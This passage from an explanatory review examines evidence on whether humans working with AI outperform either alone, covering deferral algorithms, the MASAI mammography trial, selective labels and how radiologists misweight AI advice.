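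How people and algorithms share the work also matters. In one of the few experiments that divided a task in advance, physical therapists looked at the AI's analysis of a patient and gave it feedback on particular features, and the AI then made the final assessment. It was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent without their feedback and 75 percent for the therapists alone. In another, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote from scratch.

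### Newer evidence on generative AI

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, and in 65 of the 370 results the researchers only simulated one. *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 follow-up on generative AI, found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. Combinations did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, with an average of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), or −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The intervals for 2024 and 2026 overlap, so the lower figure doesn't show that combinations are getting worse.

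The comparison with people alone uses 1,955 results, but the comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone uses only 171. More than nine in ten results on generative AI don't include a test of the AI alone, so they cannot show whether the person added anything.

AI agents did nearly all the work of the follow-up, from finding papers to extracting their numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and so did a second agent built on another company's model. The second agent agreed with 90 percent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 percent of those on full papers, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The checks were small, and two models can make the same mistake. The follow-up includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the experiments will have used models that companies have since replaced.

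As in 2024, the AI tended to outperform people on decision tasks, while the two performed about equally well on creation tasks. Combinations that divided the work did better on both measures. The researchers treat such patterns as ideas to test in future experiments, since they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests.

Reviews of health care research have found similar results. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies, which found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance but full complementarity was less common than expected. Most of the 140 studies covered by *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, which runs up to October 2025, reported benefits for teams, but they usually measured performance on a short task, not what happened to patients.

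A small experiment shows why it matters to test the AI alone. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, physicians averaged 28.97 working alone and 33.62 with a language model, a gain of 16 percent. The model alone scored 33.80. Five cases are too few to show that the model and the team were equally good, but the results give no sign that the physicians improved on the model.

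### Objections to the averages

Journals may prefer to publish successes, which would make combinations look better than they are. Such a bias is therefore unlikely to explain a negative average. Statistical tests found no clear sign of it in the comparisons with the better party, in either 2024 or 2026. They did find a clear sign in the comparisons with people alone, where smaller experiments reported larger gains, so the benefit to people is less certain than the averages of 0.64 and 0.53 suggest.

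Another objection is that laboratory tasks are too narrow. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, the journal's editors raised this about the first version of the 2024 paper, which covered 25 papers and added new experiments on writing web pages with GPT-3. Vaccaro and colleagues dropped the experiments and expanded the review to 74 papers. This answered the complaint about a single task, but they accept that the tasks researchers choose may not represent how people use AI at work.

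Many participants were also paid online workers with no special training, though the average was −0.23 for experts and non-experts alike. Even experts may have little to add in a laboratory, where a radiologist, for example, may see the scan but not the patient.

Hemmer and colleagues gave people such knowledge in an experiment on estimating house prices. The model used only tabular data, while people could also see a photograph of each house. In a second experiment, people classified images with the help of models whose abilities differed from theirs. The researchers found complementarity in both experiments. The results suggest that people can add value when their information or abilities differ from the model's, but they don't show how often this happens in workplaces.

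The typical experiment also gave participants little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that participants usually judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without being told the right answers. Only ten studies included conditions with feedback on outcomes. The average *g* against the better party was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The estimated difference was 0.34, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.69.

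Feedback seemed to matter more when the AI also explained its answers. In those cases, the average was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. But the 0.30 average comes from only 24 results, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways. Whether an experiment should include feedback also depends on the job, since a sales forecaster sees next month's sales but a radiologist may never learn what happened to a patient.

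### Whether beating both is the right bar

A reviewer of the 2024 paper objected that people are kept in high-stakes work to catch rare but serious errors, and that average performance doesn't capture this. The reviewer noted that even an error rate of 0.1 percent can cripple a software system. Suppose an algorithm makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, of which 18 do one unit of harm each and two do 100 units each. With a person involved, there are 30 errors, each doing one unit of harm. The combination is less accurate, but its errors do 30 units of harm in total, compared with 218 for the algorithm alone.

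Vaccaro and colleagues responded by recommending measures that weight errors by how serious they are. This is sensible for future studies, but many of the experiments they pooled report only overall accuracy, so the objection still applies to the average of −0.23. The reviewer, however, assumes that people do catch the rare errors, which also needs testing.

Augmentation can be too easy a test. Another reviewer pointed out that Google, Word and Photoshop also help people do better than they would alone, and persuaded the researchers to stop calling augmentation "weak synergy".

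*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* argues that complementarity shouldn't be the sole standard either. Two poor judges can achieve it by being slightly less bad together. If an algorithm is perfect, nobody can achieve it, although simply following the algorithm would be an excellent policy. And a yes-or-no test ignores the size of the gain and what it costs. The paper proposes a net gain:

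net gain = (error of the better party alone − error of the combination) − λ × cost

Here λ is the smallest improvement that an institution would accept for each unit of cost. Suppose a combination lowers the error rate from 20 to 18 percent by adding two minutes of a person's time to each case. Over 1,000 cases, it prevents 20 errors and takes 2,000 extra minutes, or 100 minutes per error. A hospital might gladly spend that time to avoid missing a tumour, while a website that sorts hotel reviews probably would not.

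The paper therefore treats past complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, along with training, monitoring and checks on different groups of people. It also advises regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement, because organisations would then focus on that measure and neglect the rest.

### Testing a system in use

Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that many organisations may be overestimating how well their current systems work. To test its own system, a hospital needs to compare at least three arms: doctors alone, the algorithm alone, and doctors with the algorithm. It should assign cases to the two groups of doctors at random, because doctors left to choose may consult the algorithm mainly on hard cases. The algorithm-only arm is easy to add, since the software can run on every case while its answers stay hidden from the doctors working alone. A fourth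 arm, in which doctors take a second look without the algorithm, would show how much of any gain comes from looking again.

The doctors should have everything they would have at work, including access to the patient. If they normally see how their cases turn out, the test should also last long enough for them to learn from the results.

Small differences take many cases to detect. Suppose the algorithm is right 80 percent of the time and the combination 76 percent. The standard formula for comparing two percentages gives about 1,700 cases in each arm for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. The hospital needs fewer cases if both judge the same ones, and more if a handful of doctors make all the decisions.

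*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* notes that a hospital must also record how the doctor and the algorithm reached each decision, including what each first proposed. The hospital needs those first answers to count good and bad overrides. An update can change which cases the algorithm gets wrong, so an old result may not hold for a new version.

### When outcomes are known for only some decisions

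All of this assumes that someone eventually learns the right answer in every case, but the decision itself often prevents that. A bank, for example, sees whether people repay the loans it grants, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

In an invented example, loan officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 of the 600 default. An algorithm would also approve 600 people: 500 of those the officers approved, of whom 40 defaulted, and 100 whom the officers refused. Its total could be between 40 and 140 defaults. It beats the officers only if fewer than 20 of those 100 people would have defaulted, which the bank can't tell from its records because it never lent to them.

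Filling the gap with the default rate of approved applicants whose files look similar assumes that the officers knew nothing beyond the file, which is the point in question. If that rate is 10 percent, the algorithm's total comes to 50 and it appears to win, but the officers may have refused those 100 people because of something they heard in the interviews. The same problem affects bail, which the reviewer who raised rare errors had cited as a field where algorithms outperform people.

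The cleanest remedy is to approve a small random share of the applicants the officers would refuse. A bank may be able to afford this, but a court can't release dangerous people as an experiment. Where cases are assigned to officers at random, researchers can use the lenient officers' approvals to see what happens to some of the people strict officers would have refused. This doesn't work for applicants whom even the most lenient officer would refuse, so researchers can only give a range for them, such as 40 to 140.

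### Testing whether experts know something the algorithm doesn't

A hospital can also test whether its doctors have useful information beyond the algorithm's data, whatever their overall accuracy. Alur and colleagues (2023) developed a method for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. They pair patients whose data are identical or nearly so. If the doctors use only those data, swapping their judgments of the two patients should not reduce accuracy on average, because any difference between the judgments is unrelated to how the patients fare. The researchers swap judgments at random within the pairs many times and count how often the shuffled judgments are at least as accurate as the real ones. If that almost never happens, the doctors probably know something that isn't in the data.

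Suppose there are 100 pairs of patients with identical data. In each pair, one patient turned out to be seriously ill, and the doctor had judged exactly one to be seriously ill. An algorithm that sees only these data must give both patients the same answer. A doctor with nothing more to go on would pick the right patient in about 50 pairs. If she picks the right one in 65, the probability of doing at least that well by luck is about 2 in 1,000. She could do this well if she knew relevant facts missing from the data, such as the fractured leg in Meehl's example.

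Alur and colleagues applied the test to physicians' decisions to admit or discharge emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The decisions appeared to use information that a standard screening score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate overall. A comparison of accuracy alone would have favored replacing the physicians, and that information would have been lost.

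If the paired patients' data in this test differ slightly, the doctors may be responding to that difference rather than to anything outside the data. Failing the test proves little when there are few close matches. The test also needs outcomes for both patients in a pair, so selective labels can distort the result, as can treatment that changes how an admitted patient fares. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* similarly notes that a later framework by Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) can guide a system's design in advance but still requires learning from past cases with known outcomes.

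Passing the test shows that the doctors have useful information, but the current system may not let them use it. If a hospital's doctors pass but do worse with the algorithm than the algorithm does alone, the hospital has reason to change how the two work together before it considers removing the doctors.

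## Dividing cases between the algorithm and the person

Doctors and an algorithm can divide cases between them instead of the algorithm advising the doctors. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) favour this approach, called deferral, because people who never see the algorithm's answer can't be misled by it, which avoids automation bias. Sorting the cases is then the hard part, because software has to choose who decides each case before anyone has looked at it.

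### Sorting by expected cost

For each case, the software estimates the probability that the algorithm will get it wrong and the probability that the person will. It adds a penalty for the person's time to the person's probability of error, then assigns the case to whichever has the lower total. The penalty is measured in errors so that the two can be added. If a hospital would do up to 20 reviews to prevent one error, the penalty for each review is 0.05.

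Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the quantity to minimise as an average over all cases:

*L* = E[ 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} × 1{*r*(*x*) = 0} + (1{*m* ≠ *y*} + *c*(*x*)) × 1{*r*(*x*) = 1} ]

Here *x* is the data on a case, *y* the right answer, *h*(*x*) the algorithm's answer, *m* the person's answer and *c*(*x*) the cost of a review. The sorting rule *r*(*x*) is 0 if the algorithm keeps the case and 1 if it passes the case on. Each 1{…} counts as 1 if the statement inside is true and as 0 otherwise. The best possible rule passes a case on when:

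P(person right | *x*) − *c*(*x*) ≥ P(algorithm right | *x*)

In an invented example, a clinic has 1,000 cases of three types.

| Type | Cases | Algorithm right | Person right | Errors prevented per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 97% (679) | 93% (651) | −0.04 |
| Medium | 200 | 80% (160) | 82% (164) | 0.02 |
| Hard | 100 | 60% (60) | 78% (78) | 0.18 |
| All | 1,000 | 899 | 893 | |

If the algorithm handles the easy cases and the person takes the other 300, they get 921 right (679 + 164 + 78), more than either alone. But the 200 medium reviews prevent only four errors. If a review is worthwhile only when it prevents more than 0.05 errors on average, only the hard cases merit one. The clinic then gets 917 right with 100 reviews instead of 921 with 300.

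In this example, deferral does no worse on any type of case than the person would alone. Donahue and colleagues showed that a blend of two opinions that beats both parties on average must do worse than the person alone on some type of case. Deferral avoids this because it uses one party's answer unchanged. The gain depends entirely on telling the types apart. If the software picked 300 cases at random to pass to the person, the clinic could expect about 897 right answers, fewer than the algorithm gets alone.

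Software that decides which cases to send to a person can still miss a one-off surprise like Meehl's broken leg, but it can use people's private knowledge when they tend to have it in certain kinds of cases. For instance, it might learn from past cases that doctors do better than the algorithm with patients who arrive by ambulance, perhaps because the crew gives them information the algorithm lacks.

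### Training the rule

Classifiers that can decline to answer are older than deferral. In *rejection learning*, each refusal costs a fixed amount, so the software declines whenever its chance of error exceeds that amount, whoever takes over. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed amount with the loss of the person who would actually decide the case, and called the result learning to defer:

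loss = sum over cases of [ (1 − *s*) × algorithm's loss + *s* × (person's loss + γ) ]

Here *s* is 1 if the software passes the case to the person, and γ is an optional penalty for doing so. If the person is equally reliable on every case, this is the same as rejection learning.

Madras and colleagues trained the rule in two ways. The simpler method sets two thresholds on the score of an already trained classifier and sends cases that score between them to the person. Because it uses only the algorithm's score, it can't adapt to someone who is good at some kinds of case and bad at others. The second method trains a neural network to produce both a prediction and a probability of passing the case on, so it can learn which kinds of case the person judges reliably.

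They tested the network on records of criminal defendants, with a simulated decision-maker who knew, unlike the algorithm, whether each defendant had gone on to reoffend violently. To make this decision-maker inconsistent, they reversed its decisions about younger defendants 30 percent of the time, which left it less accurate overall than the algorithm. The best deferring models still beat both, and they referred more of the older defendants to the decision-maker, who judged them well. We can infer little about real courts from the size of the gain, because the extra information revealed the correct answer for every violent reoffender.

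Mozannar and Sontag's method treats "pass it on" as one more answer that the classifier can give. A classifier for two diagnoses gets three outputs, which add up to one. For each past case, the training loss is:

loss = −log *p*(right diagnosis) − 1{person was right} × log *p*(pass it on)

Training always raises the output for the right diagnosis, but raises the output for passing the case on only if the person got it right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the output for each diagnosis ends up equal to that diagnosis's probability divided by one plus the person's accuracy. The output for passing the case on ends up equal to the person's accuracy divided by the same number. For a hard case in the invented clinic, the two diagnoses get 0.34 (0.60/1.78) and 0.22, and passing the case on gets 0.44, so the case goes to the person. For an easy case, the likelier diagnosis gets 0.50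 and passing the case on gets 0.48, so the algorithm keeps it.

Either way, a hospital needs past cases for which it has the data, the person's judgment and the right answer. These records are expensive to collect, and they can be impossible to complete because of selective labels, where past decisions determine which cases have a known answer.

### Why the algorithm's confidence is a poor guide

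The second estimate is needed because the person may do worse than the algorithm on the cases the algorithm is unsure about. Madras and colleagues give the example of a program that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment and passes any suspected case to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the program should answer even when its confidence is low. Suppose the person in the invented clinic were right about only 55 percent of the hard cases. A rule based on the algorithm's confidence would still pass them on, and the clinic would pay for 100 reviews and get five more wrong answers than if the algorithm had decided.

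Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, in *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, show that the benefit of dividing cases depends heavily on whether people and the algorithm find the same ones hard. They used data from an experiment in which online workers sorted 100 photographs into ten classes, alone or with advice from an AI that classified 77 of them correctly. They then used the workers' answers to simulate different ways of dividing the work. Compared with one unaided person per image, leaving everything to the AI added 8.89 percentage points of accuracy, giving everyone advice added 11.71, and dividing the images added 19.51. In that division, the AI classified the 64 easiest images, one person with advice classified each of the next 16, and several people worked on each of the 20 hardest. Some of the gain therefore came from spending the time saved on easy images on difficult ones, which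 a rule that gives each case to one person does not do.

For participants whose accuracy fell almost in step with the AI's certainty, dividing the images added 9.06 points, slightly less than the 9.36 from leaving everything to the AI. For those who did well where the AI was unsure, dividing the images added 24.01 points.

A better shortcut is to train a classifier alone, train a second model to predict when the person will be right, and give each case to whichever of the classifier and the person is more likely to be right. This is the right rule, but part of the classifier's training is wasted on cases that the person will end up taking. Mozannar and Sontag compared the shortcut with their joint training on small photographs in ten classes, using a simulated expert who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.12 percent accuracy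 and the shortcut reached 62.33 percent. With the full training set, joint training led by about one percentage point on average across experts of varying skill.

Higher accuracy can also come from using more of people's time. In a test with labels from real online workers, joint training reached 96.29 percent accuracy and the shortcut 95.09 percent, but joint training sent 48 percent of the images to a person, compared with 21 percent for the shortcut. If each review is counted as equal to 0.05 errors, the extra reviews would have slightly outweighed the gain in accuracy. The comparison is a little unfair because neither method was set up to limit reviews.

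The combined system can also treat groups less equally than either the algorithm or the person does alone. In another of their tests, a classifier wrongly flagged acceptable tweets as hateful or offensive 23 percentage points more often when they were in African-American English. For a simulated reviewer, the gap was three points. Dividing the tweets between the two by comparing their confidence produced a gap of 45 points, and joint training did not do significantly better. A hospital that tests its doctors and its algorithm separately for bias could miss this, so it has to test the combined system.

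### How hard it is to find the best division

These training methods search for a good rule but don't guarantee the best one. Mozannar and colleagues proved that finding the best rule can be infeasible even for very simple systems. Suppose the classifier and the sorting rule must each split the data with a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, and some pair of lines makes no errors. Unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false, no reasonably fast algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Without deferral, a single line that makes no errors is easy to find if one exists.

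This result is about the worst case. For moderate amounts of data, Mozannar and colleagues find the exact best pair of lines for the training cases by turning the problem into one that commercial optimisation software can solve. The hospital can then add conditions, such as a cap on the share of cases that go to doctors or a requirement that error rates be equal across groups.

Campagner and colleagues support the claim that optimal deferral is infeasible by citing *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024). That paper proves a hardness result about a related arrangement, in which the algorithm narrows the options and a person chooses among them.

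### Narrowing the options

In this arrangement, a person still decides every case, but chooses only from a *prediction set*, a shortlist of answers the algorithm has not ruled out. Conformal prediction, the usual way to build one, keeps every answer that scores above a threshold. It uses past cases to set the threshold so that the shortlist contains the right answer in, say, 95 percent of cases.

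The most likely answers don't always make the best shortlist. In De Toni and colleagues' example, three conditions have probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent. The person often confuses the second and third with the first, but never with each other. They are right 49 percent of the time when choosing among all three, and 60 percent of the time when the shortlist leaves out the most likely condition, because they always recognise the other two. Conformal prediction would never produce this shortlist, because it always includes the most likely answer first. A hospital might prefer to keep the most likely condition on the shortlist anyway, since leaving it out guarantees a wrong diagnosis for every patient who has it.

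Finding the most accurate shortlist is computationally hard, and so is getting reliably close to it. But in simulations, a simple procedure came close to the best possible accuracy by adding one answer at a time, based on which answers the person tends to confuse.

The person has to choose from the shortlist even when convinced that the right answer isn't on it. De Toni and colleagues cite a large experiment by Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez that also let people choose answers outside the shortlist. This freedom helped people get some cases right when the shortlist lacked the right answer, but it led them to get more cases wrong when the shortlist included it. Restricting people to the shortlist therefore raised accuracy on average. It also means that a doctor who knows about a fracture the software has missed can't choose the right answer if the software has left it off the shortlist.

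*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to a series of linked decisions. In the study, 1,600 people each played ten rounds of a wildfire-fighting game set in a forest of 100 tiles. On each turn, the player put out one burning tile, and the other burning tiles could set fire to their neighbours. An AI agent scored the burning tiles, and the system let players choose only among those with scores close to the best. One setting controlled how close a score had to be, from allowing only one tile to allowing any burning tile.

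At the best setting, players did 29.65 percent better than people playing freely and 2.31 percent better than the AI alone. These percentages are based on a score that is roughly the number of tiles lost to fire, so if the AI alone lost 40 tiles, narrowing the choice would save about one of them. The researchers tried more than 40 settings, and picking the best one afterwards tends to overstate the gain, although several settings beat both the people and the AI. They describe the game as a toy and want to see the method tested on real tasks. The result is still notable because the AI was far better than the players, and in most experiments adding a weaker person to a stronger algorithm makes performance worse.

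### The MASAI trial

Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested a cautious way of dividing cases between software and radiologists in ordinary breast screening. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI arm, software helped determine whether one or two radiologists read each scan.

*Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* describes an earlier version of the software, Transpara, which looks for calcifications and soft tissue lesions. It rates each suspicious region from 1 to 100, then gives the whole examination a risk score from 1 to 10 based on the most suspicious finding. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the MASAI trial sent scans with low or intermediate risk to one radiologist and those with high risk to two. The trial used the software both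 to divide the cases and to support the radiologists' decisions, and a radiologist still read every scan.

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, which just missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5 percent in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives later figures of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29 percent, and reports that radiologists had 44 percent less reading work.

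Finding more cancers at screening is only useful if it spares women harm later. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) therefore report the trial's final results for *interval cancers*, which they define as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last scheduled screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 women. The trial showed that AI support was not meaningfully worse, as it was designed to do, but the 12 percent reduction could be due to chance.

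Epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening* also reports that the AI arm had fewer invasive interval cancers and fewer larger ones. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. Specificity, the share of healthy women that screening cleared, was 98.5 percent in both arms.

Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from finding about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Later screening rounds would have caught some of the other extra cancers, and some might never have caused harm. The European panel argues that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit, though longer follow-up would be better evidence.

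The evidence for saving radiologists' time is firmer, and AJMC quotes Gommers as saying the results potentially justify using AI to ease their workload. The results don't justify letting the software clear low-risk scans by itself, because no arm of the trial tested that. The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from sorting the scans and how much from the decision support.

### When the cases or the people change

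Madras and colleagues treat the person as a fixed black box, and Mozannar and Sontag assume that future cases come from the same population as past ones. Both assumptions can fail once a system is in use.

Suppose the invented clinic buys a new scanner, and the algorithm's accuracy on easy cases drops from 97 to 88 percent while the person's stays at 93. The clinic's rule still assigns those cases to the algorithm. The divided system now gets 858 cases right, fewer than the 893 the person would get alone. The clinic may not notice, because no person looks at easy cases any more. It could check a random 5 percent of them, or 35 cases, against what later happened to the patients. It would expect about one error per check before the change and four after it, so a few such checks would probably reveal the problem.

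Reviewers can also be overloaded. On the 300 medium and hard cases, the person gets 242 right and the algorithm would get 220. If rushing through a full queue lowers the person's accuracy by more than about seven percentage points, the clinic would do better to leave everything to the algorithm. A cap on referrals helps, provided the clinic uses the reviews on the hard cases first. Newer research addresses parts of this problem. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers deferral when the available experts change, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method for controlling how much work each expert receives.

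The person's accuracy on hard cases may change once those are the only cases left. The 78 percent in the example was measured when one in ten of the person's cases was hard. With more time for each hard case, and the knowledge that the algorithm found it difficult, the person might do better. But an unbroken run of hard cases is tiring, and someone who no longer sees ordinary cases may forget what they look like. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that screening radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of them with no sign of cancer. If software handled the clear scans, cancer would be much more common among the rest, and radiologists might start to judge a doubtful shadow differently.

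At 0.05 errors per review, the hard cases are worth passing on as long as the person gets more than 65 percent of them right. It is hard to tell from the existing evidence whether a real doctor would stay above that. The simulated experts in the early deferral papers can't tire or lose practice, and the radiologists in MASAI still read easy scans as well as hard ones. A clinic could mix some unmarked easy cases into the doctor's queue, which would keep the doctor in practice and provide the random check on the algorithm.

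## Advice to a person who makes the final decision

When an algorithm advises a person instead of dividing the cases with her, she has to combine its recommendation with her own judgment in every case. A doctor first forms a view from the scan and the patient, then compares it with the recommendation. If the two differ, she has to weigh them before settling on an answer, and for that she needs some idea of how accurate each is and what evidence it rests on. If the recommendation appears on the screen together with the case, she may never form a view of her own.

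The person who makes the final decision can err in two opposite ways, through automation bias or through *under-reliance*, which means rejecting right advice and keeping a wrong answer of her own (reliance pattern 010). Campagner and colleagues call under-reliance "detrimental self-reliance" and link it to anchoring on one's own first answer. A remedy for one error can make the other worse. The radiologists in the knee study rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, so a warning to distrust the algorithm would have prevented few of their errors. Such a warning might have helped the colorectal endoscopists, who erred more often by following wrong advice.

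### Counting the same evidence twice

A doctor can also go wrong when she and the algorithm agree, if she treats its recommendation as independent of what she has already seen, a mistake called correlation neglect.

Suppose 20 percent of the patients sent for a certain X-ray have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. A doctor sees a shadow on one patient's X-ray that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in the others. The odds rise to 4 to 4, or 50 percent. The algorithm then flags the patient because of the same shadow. The flag adds no new evidence, so she should stay at 50 percent. If she counts the shadow twice, she multiplies the odds by four again and reaches 80 percent.

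She can even move in the wrong direction. Suppose the algorithm also detects a second feature, too faint for her to notice, that is half as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, and that the two features are otherwise unrelated. Together they double the usual odds, so the algorithm reports 33 percent. Because the algorithm has used all her evidence and the second feature, she should lower her estimate from 50 percent to 33. But if she treats the report as independent evidence, she will double her own even odds because 33 percent is above the usual 20, and raise her estimate to 67 percent.

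### When advice helps and when it harms

Amin and colleagues work out what this mistake costs. The person in their model knows how accurate she and the algorithm are, but treats all of the algorithm's clues as new. When she estimates a number, her expected squared error with advice is:

error = 1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*², where *T* = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

Here τ₀, τ_H and τ_A measure the information in her background knowledge, her clues and the algorithm's clues, and λ is the information overlap. The first term is the error she would have if nothing overlapped, and the second is the error that overlap adds. Her error without advice is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H), and the algorithm's error on its own is 1/(τ₀ + τ_A).

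The table applies these formulas to three levels of overlap that Amin and colleagues plot, with background knowledge worth as much as the person's clues. The other figures are the algorithm's information divided by the person's, so 1 means both have the same amount.

| Information overlap | Advice makes the person worse | The pair beats both | The algorithm alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (low) | Never | Below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
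| 67% (middle) | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% (high) | Always | Never | Above 1.00 |

Overlap is low below 50 percent, where the algorithm adds more new information than it repeats and even a weak algorithm helps. Middle overlap runs from 50 percent to ½ + τ_H/(2(τ₀ + τ_H)), and anything above that is high. This upper border is 75 percent here, and it rises as the person's own clues gain weight relative to her background knowledge.

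Say the doctor has 20 clues, her background knowledge is worth another 20, and she already has two thirds of the algorithm's clues. An algorithm with nine clues, three of them new to her, would cut her squared error by 7 percent if she used it perfectly. Because she counts the other six twice, her error rises by 1.6 percent instead. With 15 clues, the algorithm lowers her error by about 1 percent. With 24, it lowers her error by 6 percent, but the algorithm alone would be 9 percent better than she is unaided.

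The last column assumes that a person goes on double counting however long she works with the algorithm, which is why the algorithm eventually does better alone. In this model, someone who combined the evidence correctly would always add something to the algorithm, so deciding without her would never be best. Amin and colleagues say that automation becomes unavoidable if algorithms improve and people's use of them does not, and they leave learning to future work. It is hard to tell from experiments how fast people would learn, because participants have so rarely been given the right answers.

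### Radiologists with good advice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested advice on 227 professional radiologists, most of whom they recruited through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The cases were chest X-rays of 324 past patients in Stanford University's healthcare system. The researchers showed radiologists the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both.

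The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image. It gave a probability for each possible finding, and the main analysis covers two broad ones: opacity in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. To determine the correct answers, the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai for probabilities and counted a finding as present if their average probability exceeded 50 percent.

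Three versions of the experiment guarded against different problems:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 in each of the four conditions, and never saw a patient twice.
- 33 read 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
- 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then read the same patients with it.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, which means that a randomly chosen patient with a finding had an 85 percent chance of getting a higher probability from the AI than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5. Combining the AI's probabilities with the radiologists' in the best way would have raised the AUC to 0.88.

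The radiologists didn't achieve that gain. When they could see the AI's probabilities, their own moved 18 percent closer to the AI's but on average got no closer to the panel's answers. Clinical history reduced the average gap between their probabilities and the panel's answers by 4 percent. So the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked, and could use it when it came in a familiar form.

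The average effect was about zero because gains and losses offset each other. The AI's advice made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. Advice also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident, rightly or wrongly, that nothing was there.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. First, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight. On a scale where correct use of the evidence gives each source a weight of 1, they gave their own evidence an estimated 0.88 and the AI's 0.26. Second, they seem to have treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, though both drew on the same X-ray. Of the three models of their behaviour that the researchers compared, the one that included this mistake as well fit best.

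Underweighting alone can't explain the harm, because someone who moves too little in the right direction still gains from advice. Double counting can send people the wrong way. In the pneumonia example, a doctor with the estimated weights would go from 50 percent to 54, when she should go down to 33. Similarly, when the AI gave a probability between 20 and 60 percent, the radiologists raised their own on average, although a correct combination would have lowered it. When the model of their behavior predicted a move in the wrong direction, seeing the AI's prediction increased their average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it predicted a move in the right direction that didn't go too far, the error fell by 0.095.

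About 60 percent of the radiologists had used AI in radiology before. The researchers told all of them that the tool used only the X-ray, reported its accuracy and showed them 50 examples of its output. Only 16 percent thought it inaccurate. Paying some of the radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference.

The panel's opinion may differ from what the patients had, but the results held when the standard was set in several other ways. The researchers hadn't registered the model of the two mistakes in advance, so it is less certain than the finding that advice didn't help on average. Still, 48 percent of the radiologists improved with the AI. Experience and unaided accuracy didn't reliably predict who improved, but the paper cites work by Martin (2026) in which those with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

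Given how these radiologists used the AI, the best policy would have been to give most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist using the AI. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would have given many more cases to a radiologist using the AI.

### First opinions, explanations and pauses

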